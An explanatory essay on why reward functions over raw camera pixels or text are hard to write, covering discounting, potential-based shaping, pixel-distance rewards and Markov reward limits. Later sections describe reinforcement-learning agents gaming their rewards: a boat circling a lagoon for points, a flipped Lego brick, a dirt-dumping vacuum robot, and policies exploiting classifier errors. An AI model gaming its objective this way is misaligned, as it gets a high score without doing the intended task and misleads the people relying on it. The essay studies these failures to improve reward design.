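# Why reward functions over raw observations are hard to write, and what is used instead

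## Rewards, states and observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what happens, and training adjusts the program so that its later behaviour earns a higher total. Someone has to supply the reward function. This is easy for a board game, where the function can give one point for a win and nothing otherwise. For a robot that sees through cameras, or a program that writes text, the designer can often recognise a good result at a glance without knowing how to describe it in code. Researchers then use other material, such as sensor readings, recordings of people doing the task, comparisons between two attempts, pictures of the finished job, or evaluations from a large pretrained network.

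### Agent, policy and return

The agent is the learner, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a small motor command. The action changes the environment, and the agent then receives a reward and the next observation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial description that may omit information. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …).

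Training needs a single figure by which to rank trajectories. That figure is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The environment or the policy may involve chance, so the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over the trajectories it might produce.

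The discount factor γ makes early rewards count for more than late ones. It also keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. This small difference is enough to favour the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

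### State and observation

Textbooks usually write the reward as R(s, a), which maps a state and an action to a number. In a simulator, a programmer can compute this function directly because the state is in the computer's memory. With a robot in a real kitchen, the programmer can't read the state this way. A reward computed from the camera image alone is a different function, r(o), whose only input is the observation. The difference can be easy to miss because, as OpenAI points out, authors often write s where o would be correct.

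The two functions can agree only if the observation determines every fact the reward depends on. Suppose a camera points straight down at a table. In state s₁ a block rests on a plate, in state s₂ a gripper holds it a few millimetres above the plate, and the two images are identical. R is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, but r(o) has the same value in both, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Neither better programming nor a learned function can fix this if the input is still the same image.

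Observations can omit or distort parts of the state. One object can hide another, sensors add noise, and a single frame shows where a thing is but not how fast it moves. Different states can also produce the same observation, which is called perceptual aliasing. Murphy's example is a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. A 1996 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. For any fixed rule that chooses an action from the current observation alone, there is some starting point from which the agent never reaches the printer, so the average number of steps is infinite.

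Many systems treat the last few images as one observation, which is called frame stacking. This recovers speed and direction, which a single image doesn't show, but loses anything that happened before the oldest frame. Some goals need a history even when the state is known. Murphy gives the example of the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool" from the video game Minecraft. It is hard to tell from one moment, or from one step to the next, whether the player has done that. The MineDojo project, which trained agents in the game, therefore scored how well the last K frames together matched the text of the goal.

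Observations are also large. Four greyscale game frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Two colour cameras at 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, produce 301,056. Researchers call such inputs high-dimensional because each number is one dimension. For text, the number of possible inputs is more informative. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A reward function has to give a sensible number for any of them that might turn up.

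### A red block and a blue plate

Take a robot arm with the instruction to put a red block on a blue plate. The block is a cube with 4 cm edges and the plate is flat, with a radius of 10 cm. Let (x_b, y_b, z_b) be the centre of the block and (x_p, y_p, z_p) the centre of the plate's upper surface, all in centimetres. With exact positions to hand, the reward fits on one line:

R(s) = 1 if √((x_b − x_p)² + (y_b − y_p)²) < 7 and |z_b − z_p − 2| < 0.5 and the gripper is open; otherwise 0.

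The thresholds come from the geometry of the block and plate. Seen from above, a corner of the block is 2.8 cm from its centre, so a block whose centre lies within 7 cm of the plate's centre is entirely over the plate. A block at rest on the plate has its centre 2 cm above the surface. The test for an open gripper rules out cases where the robot is still holding the block in place. The episode ends as soon as the reward is 1.

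This line uses only six coordinates and the state of the gripper. But the two cameras output 301,056 numbers, none of which is x_b, and nobody knows how to write the corresponding line over those numbers.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The one-line reward is sparse, meaning it is 0 in almost every state. Murphy notes that even a correct reward can be hard to optimise when it is sparse, because the agent gets feedback only when it happens to reach the goal, which is rare. An untrained arm moves more or less at random. If one random episode in 100,000 ended with the block on the plate, and each episode took 20 seconds, the robot would work for about 23 days on average before its first success, and every attempt until then would earn a reward of 0.

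A dense reward gives graded feedback throughout the task. The designer might use the negative distance between the block and the plate, or add a point for every move that brings the block nearer. The agent then learns something from almost every action. However, changing the reward in this way may also change which policy is best.

The failure occurs even in a small version of the block task. Suppose that each action moves the block 10 cm, that the third action in a direct approach sets it down on the plate, and that γ = 0.9. The designer gives a reward of 1 for success and adds a bonus of 1 for each move towards the plate. Going straight to the plate earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses and 0.81 for finishing the task, a total of 3.52. Moving the block one step nearer and one step back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy under this reward never puts the block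 down.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### Potential-based shaping

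Adding guidance of this sort to a task's own reward is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, with higher numbers for states that look closer to success. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, add to the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

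A move towards the goal now earns a bonus, and a move away costs roughly what the return journey will bring in. Over a whole episode nearly everything cancels. For three steps, with each step's F discounted like any other reward, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. For an episode of T steps, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the shaped return as the original return plus γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The γᵀΦ(s_T) term disappears if the final state has zero potential, or if the task is endless, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on the policy. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

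For the block, let Φ be minus the number of moves still needed, so Φ is −3 at a start three moves away and 0 at success. The two kinds of guidance then compare as follows.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Plus 1 per move nearer | Plus potential-based F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the plate | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| One step back on the way | 0.66 | 3.85 | 3.66 |
| To and fro for ever | 0.00 | 5.26 | 3.00 |

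The simple bonus turns the ranking upside down. The potential-based one adds exactly 3 to each row.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping holds even if Φ is chosen poorly. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from a positive linear transformation, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen observes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value function, which gives the expected return from each state under the best policy. Knowing that function in advance would amount to having solved the task, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one experiment in the 1999 paper, an agent on a grid received a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The estimate was the negative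 of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second experiment, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential was based on how many it had already collected. A designer could treat the block similarly, with the potential rising once the gripper has the block and again once the block is over the plate.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Each step's F subtracts the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, but no later step subtracts the potential added by the last one. Suppose an episode also ends when the robot drops the block on the table, one move short of the plate. If Φ = −1 in that state, the total reward includes a penalty of γᵀ that was not in the original task. A potential with positive values would instead add a bonus for dropping the block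 nearby. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state, including failures, removes the problem.

The potential may even change while the agent learns, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Current training systems add complications, for instance when they reuse stored experience or rescale rewards automatically. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantee still holds under these conditions, and says it is unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts is related to the learner's stability.

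Shaping makes a reward easier to learn from, but if R gives 1 for the wrong outcome, the shaped reward has the same wrong optimum. And Φ is a function of the state, so computing a potential based on distance requires the same coordinates as the one-line reward.

### Training a classifier

When the coordinates are missing, a neural network can sometimes classify the observation instead. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a classifier, someone collects inputs with the correct answers, such as photographs labelled "on the plate" or "not on the plate". The network turns the pixels of each photograph into one score per label, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A loss function then measures the error, typically as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label,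 so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, makes a small adjustment, and repeats this on new batches of photographs many thousands of times. Testing the network on photographs kept out of training then shows whether it also works on new pictures.

The output of such a network can itself serve as a reward, which is the simplest kind of learned reward model. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019) describes an example in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. A user labeled video frames by whether they showed a given situation, such as the craft being level and nearly stationary, and roughly 400 labeled examples were enough to train a robust classifier. But the classifier used the game's own observations,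 which include the craft's angle and velocity, so this figure doesn't indicate how many photographs of blocks and plates a camera-based classifier would need.

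## Why a reward over pixels or text is hard to write

The one-line reward for the block has no known counterpart over camera pixels. The explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. The task is a condition on the world, or on what a person would judge, rather than on the numbers the agent receives.
2. The observations that satisfy this condition have no short description in pixels or tokens.
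3. Programmers write short descriptions.
4. Training searches for observations where the written rule and the intended task part.

If all four premises hold, a hand-written reward over raw observations will be wrong for some observations, and training will tend to lead the agent to those. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* makes the practical point that hand-written rewards suit problems whose states come as features a human understands, or whose goals are easy to express in an ordinary programming language. Each premise has exceptions, however, which account for most of the cases where a hand-written reward over observations works.

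### The task is about the world or a judgement

A robot told to put a block on a plate has a goal that concerns the objects, not the camera image. If it held a photograph of the finished job in front of the camera, the image would be right, but the block would still be on the table. With text, success often depends on the reader. An apology is sincere if its recipient takes it to be sincere, so the tokens matter only through their effect on that person.

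Some tasks are conditions on the observation itself, such as "turn the screen black" or "write exactly 100 words". For these tasks, r(o) can be exactly right.

A person's judgement may also not be fixed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not only on its current state. A trainer might praise a clumsy grasp in the first hour and ignore the same grasp in the tenth. No single function of the observation would then match the trainer's rewards, and the designer must first decide whose judgement counts and at what point in training.

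### Comparing pixels with a picture of the goal

One very short rule is to photograph the finished job and reward the agent for making the camera image look like the photograph. Let g be the goal image and o the current one, with each pixel's brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The squared distance between them is

d(o, g) = Σᵢ (oᵢ − gᵢ)²

and the reward is −d. Take a black image of 64 by 64 pixels, with the block as a white square of 8 by 8 pixels and the goal position well away from the edges. If the block is k pixels to one side of the goal, k columns of 8 pixels are black where they should be white, and another k columns are white where they should be black. The distance is therefore 16k, until k reaches 8 and the two squares no longer overlap.

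| What the camera shows | Squared distance to the goal image |
|---|---|
| Block at the goal | 0 |
| Block 4 pixels to one side | 64 |
| Block 8 pixels (one width) to one side | 128 |
| Block at the edge of the table | 128 |
| No block at all | 64 |
| Block at the goal, background brighter by 0.2 | about 161 |

An empty table has a distance of only 64, because only the 64 goal pixels are wrong, so the reward is higher with the block gone than with the block one width away. The block can occupy 57 × 57 = 3,249 positions in the image, and in only 37 of them does it earn more than an empty table. In 3,024 positions, or 93% of them, the block doesn't overlap the goal and the reward is always −128, so the agent can't learn from it which way to move the block. In the last row, 4,032 background pixels are each wrong by 0.2, which gives a distance of 4,032 × 0.2² ≈ 161. The finished task under a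 brighter lamp therefore scores lower than any unfinished one under the old lamp.

The same problem occurs with real images. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, reject pixel distance as a reward because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images. *Know Thyself* (2021) points out that a pixel-wise cost also weights large objects more than small ones, and that the robot's own arm frequently dominates it. Distances between the features of a pretrained vision network can be just as uneven. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, found that for one such network the background contributed 64% of the distance, the robot 33% and the object to be moved less than 3%.

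In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained agents with pixel distance as the reward. In one experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional game environment had to walk up to an object shown in five example pictures. It succeeded in 33.0% of trials with pixel distance, compared with 77.8% when the reward came from a classifier that had learned from other tasks which features of a goal image matter.

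But pixel distance did better in another experiment by Xie and colleagues, where a simulated gripper had to bend a rope into a given shape. They call it a reasonably good measure there, and attribute this to clean images with a fixed background. Even so, its median error was 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the classifier and 0.16 for a reward computed from the rope's true position.

*Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) makes the best case for image comparison. It compares images by a hand-designed summary of their edges instead of by raw brightness. For Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the goal image was a plain black screen. The agent came close to the best possible score and beat a second agent that earned a point for every brick, although Edwards and colleagues think the second agent probably needed a better-tuned learning rate. Breakout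 suits this reward unusually well because the player is supposed to make things disappear, and the reward is higher for an empty image.

Another short rule works better than pixel distance on the toy table. A program can find the centre of the block by averaging the row and column numbers of all pixels brighter than 0.5, then reward the agent for moving this centre closer to the goal. The reward rises as the block approaches the goal from any position, and a background of 0.2 doesn't affect it. But the rule works only while the block is the only white object in view. If a white gripper tip of the same size appears 20 pixels from the block, the average shifts by 10 pixels and the reward is wrong again.

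Liu and Ding's measurements show that the difficulty lies in identifying which pixels belong to the object. In 21 simulated kitchen tasks, they compared the centre of the object's pixels with the corresponding centre in the goal image. In images without the robot arm, this ranked outcomes much as the true distance to the goal did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order. For the distance between whole images in network features, the correlation was at most 0.11. However, the simulator had identified the object's pixels, and with that information the rest of the reward takes little code to write.

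A user can supply part of the reward by hand. In *Visual Foresight* (2018), the user selects a pixel on an object and a point to which the robot should move it. These two points define the goal, but to use them the robot needs a learned model that predicts where the selected pixel will go.

### The length of the test

People often object that some very large outputs are easy to check. A program can test for checkmate with a page or two of code, because the rules of chess define checkmate. A worked solution to a sum may be one of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, but a program can check it by comparing the final number with a stored answer. One line of code can test whether all 301,056 numbers from the robot's cameras are zero.

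The objection is right that high dimension alone doesn't make a reward hard to write. The difficulty depends on how long the test is, meaning how much someone has to write down to separate success from failure. The easy tests are short either because they ignore nearly all of the input or because someone has already defined success in formal rules. They can still miss something, since a correct final number may follow from faulty reasoning.

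It is harder to show that a particular test must be long. Counting shows only that nearly all tests must be. There are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a yes-or-no test gives an answer for each, so there are 2 to the power 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible tests. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of up to a million bits, so nearly all tests have no program that short. But "every pixel is black" does have one, and counting alone can't rule out that "the block is on the plate" does too.

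Trained networks provide some evidence, since a network that recognises things is itself a description of how to recognise them. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed such networks by deleting most of the weights and storing the rest at low precision. A network that reads handwritten digits shrank to 8.1 KiB, and one that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, shrank to 452 KiB. The one-line reward for the block has about 110 characters, so the digit network is about 75 times as long and the photograph network about 4,200 times. The digit network is longer even though its images have only 784 pixels each, while the one-line reward checks 301,056 numbers for blackness.

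These sizes are upper limits. A shorter program might exist, since nobody has proved that a test for a block on a plate has to be long. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) showed that large networks compress much further than earlier work had suggested.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language had a command that finds named objects in a picture, the test for the block would again fit on one line. In the mathematical theory of description length, switching languages changes the length of any shortest description by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. Here the translator could include an entire vision network. Lotfi and colleagues similarly found that starting from a network pretrained on other images shortened the description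 of a network for a new task. The second premise is therefore best read as a claim about people who start from ordinary code and raw pixels or tokens, and it is much weaker for someone who has a good pretrained model.

### What a programmer knows how to write

Programmers do write programs that are millions of lines long, so the third premise needs qualifying. They can say what each part of such a program should do and test it separately. Tax software, for example, follows published rules. Nobody has comparable rules for recognizing a block, because a person who sees one can't report which combinations of brightness led to that conclusion.

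A test can be short and still be impossible to write by hand if nobody knows what it should contain. The digit network is 8.1 KiB and would fill only about four printed pages, but no programmer could have written them, because the numbers came from fitting the network to 60,000 labelled images.

Edwards and colleagues give the example of a robot that folds origami. The designer would have to define correctness separately for every figure, and it isn't even obvious which variables should describe a half-folded sheet. Xie and colleagues met the same difficulty in a game experiment, where they counted a trial as a success if the target object appeared in the lower third of the agent's view. Although this criterion is easy to state, they found it difficult to engineer a measure of success, so a human evaluated the trials.

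Engineers do build vision systems for particular tasks. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues) reports that people who train policies from images often get the reward from specialised computer vision or from motion capture, which tracks objects with extra equipment. These solutions take work for each new task, and they replace the rule over raw pixels with one over something easier to handle.

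### What training finds

An incorrect rule does harm only if the agent produces the observations on which it is wrong. On the toy table, suppose the block starts 20 pixels from its goal. A push of 5 pixels in the right direction leaves the reward at −128, while a push that sends the block off the table raises it to −64. An agent that tries pushes at random may therefore learn to push the block off the table. In constant light, the correct image still gets the highest reward, but the agent has to come across that image first.

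Other rules give the highest reward to the wrong behavior. If a programmer rewards a polite reply by counting "please" and "thank you", the highest-scoring reply of a given length contains only those words. Fu and colleagues repeat an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner robot earns reward for picking up dirt. The robot can keep earning reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

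Training increases the agent's reward, so a mistake in the rule matters only if the agent can reach it, training comes across it, and it yields enough reward to compete with the real task. Edwards and colleagues' agents learned to play well from an imperfect measure of similarity. But their reward was always positive, so an agent could keep collecting it without ever finishing. The researchers limited the number of steps partly for this reason.

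Learned rules have the same weakness. In the rope experiment, Xie and colleagues found that on most tasks where their classifier had produced a poor policy, the policy still received a high score from the classifier, so it was exploiting the classifier's errors. How far such errors grow as training continues depends on both the reward and the optimiser.

### Recognition, omission and visibility problems

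Rewards fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In a recognition problem, the designer can recognise success on sight but cannot write a program that does so. In an omission problem, the criterion, whether written or learned, leaves out something the designer cares about. In a visibility problem, the observation lacks the information needed to tell whether the task was done.

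Two checks usually separate these three problems. The first is to give a careful person exactly what the evaluator receives. If the person can't tell success from failure because both can produce the same observation, the problem is visibility. The hovering gripper under an overhead camera is an example, and the remedy is a second camera or some other source of information. The second check is to imagine that the program could read the full state of the world. If the criterion would still accept an outcome the designer rejects, the criterion omits something. If neither check finds a fault but there is still no program that computes the criterion from the observation, the problem is recognition.

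The one-line reward for the block is 1 even if the arm knocks over a glass on the way, and perfect coordinates don't change this. We could add a penalty for the glass, but its size is hard to choose. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Littman and others on how hard it is to set penalties for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The size of the penalty determines what the agent does. In Murphy's example of discounting, finishing two steps sooner raised the return by about 0.017. If a shortcut saves those two steps but scuffs the wall, any discounted penalty below 0.017 makes scuffing the better policy.

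A single machine can have more than one of these problems. The vacuum cleaner's reward counts the dirt it picks up but omits the dirt it drops. A better criterion would be whether the room is clean, but Fu and colleagues observe that the robot never gets direct feedback from the world about this and has to estimate it from its observations. Correcting the omission therefore exposes a visibility problem. Similarly, if the robot chips the underside of the plate, a criterion that ignores damage is incomplete, but adding damage to it doesn't help if the camera shows only the top.

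Plagiarism is a harder case. Suppose someone asks an agent for an original picture, and the agent modifies an existing one. The result may look good enough to satisfy a criterion that omits originality. Adding originality to the criterion isn't enough, because the finished picture doesn't show whether the agent copied it. That depends on how the agent made the picture, so this is a visibility problem.

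A judge could search for the source, but it may have to compare the result with every existing picture, while the agent needs to look at only one to make a derivative. A more intelligent judge would still be at a disadvantage, because it doesn't know which picture the agent used. A record of what the agent looked at would help if the agent copied from a file, but not if it had memorised the picture in its weights during training, because the record would then show nothing unusual.

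Some cases don't fit the definitions neatly. The text of a long computer program, together with the rules of its language, determines what the program will do on a given input, so strictly speaking nothing is invisible. But even an experienced reader may miss a serious bug, so nobody knows success on sight either. For an evaluator with limited time, this is like a visibility problem, except that more time or better tools can help without any new observation.

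### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In all of these cases, a suitable reward over the full state might still exist, even if it is hard to write or compute. But Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards, the standard form in reinforcement learning, cannot express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier.

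A variation on the block shows why. The robot puts a block on either the left or the right plate. Someone takes the block away, and the robot then places a second one. The task is to use the same plate both times, whichever it is. At the second decision, the state contains no trace of the first. Let f be the reward for the first placement and h the reward for the second, each depending only on the plate, L or R. The total returns of the four possible policies then satisfy

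[f(L) + γh(L)] + [f(R) + γh(R)] = [f(L) + γh(R)] + [f(R) + γh(L)].

The left side adds up what the two policies that keep to one plate earn, and the right side does the same for the two that switch. Since the sums are equal, no choice of rewards can make both policies that keep to one plate earn more than both that switch. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, and another in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but the state records only its position.

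The obstacle here is that the state does not record which plate the robot used first, and perfect cameras or unlimited programmers would not change that. If the state did record it, a reward of 1 for a matching second placement would express the task exactly. In practice, the result is often a reason to add history to the state or the reward, but Abel and colleagues caution that rewards over whole histories become hard to learn as the histories grow longer.

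Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, deterministic policies, and three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them. Because the sets were random and not drawn from what people want robots to do, the result is weak evidence of how often the limit matters in practice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies more recognisable kinds of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the designer cares about risk as well as the average result, and derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express them.

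Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it needs a complete description of the environment and the task. If every possible image of the toy table counted as a state, that description would have to cover 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, even if each pixel were only black or white.

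## Writing the reward on sensors, simulator state or program checks

A reward function can take inputs other than the agent's own observation. The one-line reward for the block needs six coordinates and the state of the gripper, and a designer who can measure these without interpreting an image can use it unchanged. On a real robot, the measurements come from added sensors, and in a simulator, they come from the computer's memory. For text and code, a program can sometimes check the finished output.

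### Sensors and coloured pixels

*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes rewards of this kind for three tasks on a real robot arm, each giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the simplest task, the arm picks up a foam block. The program compares the actual width of the gripper's opening with the commanded width. If the fingers have stopped moving but are further apart than commanded, something must be between them, and the reward is 1 once the gripper has risen 2 cm while holding it.

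For opening a drawer, the researchers stuck a red patch on the drawer's side and installed an extra camera that can see the patch only when the drawer is open. They used this camera only to compute the reward, and the policy used a different camera on the robot's wrist. In the last task, the robot hangs a red cloth on a metal hook. The reward is 1 when the gripper is wide open, the red pixels have stopped moving and the highest red pixel is above a set height.

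These rules work because the researchers arranged the scene around them. The drawers stand in a fixed position, and the cloth is the only red object in view. A second red object would cause errors, as the white gripper tip did on the toy table. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking coloured pixels as an example of the fragile rules that real-robot rewards often depend on. A new task also needs a new patch, camera or threshold, and someone who knows how to choose it.

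In the cloth task, the arm collides with the hook if the gripper moves directly beneath it, and the test for success does not check for collisions. The researchers therefore added another rule, which ended the episode with a reward of 0 whenever the gripper entered that region.

For the red block, a designer could put a small scale under the blue plate. Suppose the block weighs 40 grams, and the reward is 1 when the reading has risen by 38 to 42 grams and the gripper is open. This is much easier to build than a vision system. It also solves the overhead camera's visibility problem, because a block held a few millimetres above the plate adds nothing to the reading. However, the scale measures force only as a stand-in for the presence of the block, so the arm can get the same reading by pressing lightly on the plate with an open finger.

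### Simulator state

A simulator gives the reward program exact positions and can also run many copies of a scene in parallel. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tabletop tasks in 2,048 simulated environments at once. A reward of a few lines adds almost no computation to each step.

On a real table the program can't look up positions, so the usual approach is to train in the simulator and move only the finished policy to the robot, since a trained policy needs observations but no reward. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) did this in *CoRe* with a robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, among other tasks. Their policy succeeded in 90% of simulated trials and 80% of real ones, with 20 trials of each. The policy still needed the objects' positions, so the researchers used printed markers that a camera can locate, and tracked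 the corners of a cloth and points on a rope by colour.

This approach has drawbacks. Someone has to build a simulator that resembles the real scene, and Ni and colleagues had to rearrange theirs to match their laboratory. The agent can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. If the robot is to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, it still needs a reward on the real table.

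### The flipped Lego brick

Exact coordinates remove the recognition problem. A program can use them to test whether one object is on top of another, and the designer only has to specify which test to use. The omission problem remains, as an experiment at DeepMind showed.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent received the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of both bricks. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. The agent could not learn from a reward for the finished stack alone because it was too sparse, so the researchers wrote one that rises as the agent gets further through the task.

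| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the first brick | Rises as the gripper gets nearer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reach it | Gripper is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp it | Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carry it | Rises as the held brick nears its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack it | Bricks are stacked | 1 |

With only the rewards for grasping and stacking, the agent slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the reward also included the two stages that rise smoothly. Policies trained on the full task succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

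While designing this reward, the researchers encountered several unexpected failures. One agent learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Another held the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the reward for grasping before it earned the reward for stacking.

The rewards in the table show how this can happen. Suppose an agent holds the brick just above its place and earns nearly 0.5 per step. If it lets go, the brick settles properly with probability p, and the agent earns 1 per step from then on. Otherwise the brick falls, and the agent earns nothing more in that episode. Letting go therefore raises the expected total only if p is above about one half. For an agent that has hardly ever stacked a brick, p is far below that, so it does better by holding on.

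In the best-known failure, the agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise much more easily by turning the brick upside down than by stacking it. In Popov and colleagues' narrower account, the flip earned the reward for grasping because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. They had assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it, but flipping the brick could also raise the point they measured to that height.

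In both versions, the simulator had the exact position of every part of both bricks, but the reward was based on a poor choice of these positions. Krakovna and colleagues say a better rule would include the conditions that the top face is above the bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick.

The same mistake would be even worse with the red block and the blue plate. Suppose the reward is the height above the table of the face the block starts on. If the plate is 1 cm thick, placing the block on it raises that face by 1 cm. Turning the block upside down on the table raises the face by 4 cm, so the agent would get more reward for flipping the block than for placing it on the plate.

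Popov and colleagues also reduced the need for shaping by starting each episode from a random point along a successful run by a controller that could already do the task. Some episodes therefore began with the brick already in the gripper, close to its destination. With this change, the agent learned the full task from a reward given only for a finished stack. It needed about a tenth of the experience that the shaped reward had required without these starting points. This method avoids mistakes in the intermediate rewards, but it needs a person or program that can already do the task, and the test for a finished stack still has to be right.

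### The boat that didn't finish the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for making progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle widely and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

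The game computes its score exactly, so the measurement was not at fault. The score was good enough for people because they already want to finish the race, but an agent has that aim only if the reward includes it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so it could change which policy was best.

A reward of 1 for crossing the finish line would rule out the circling, but it would be sparse, so a designer who wanted faster learning would soon add points along the course again.

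### Trial and error by experts

The brick and the boat are anecdotes, so they don't show how often designers make such mistakes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, meaning that they tried a reward, looked at the result and adjusted the numbers.

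The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the last step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The participants had to choose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

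Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with 47% when the two were as far apart as possible.

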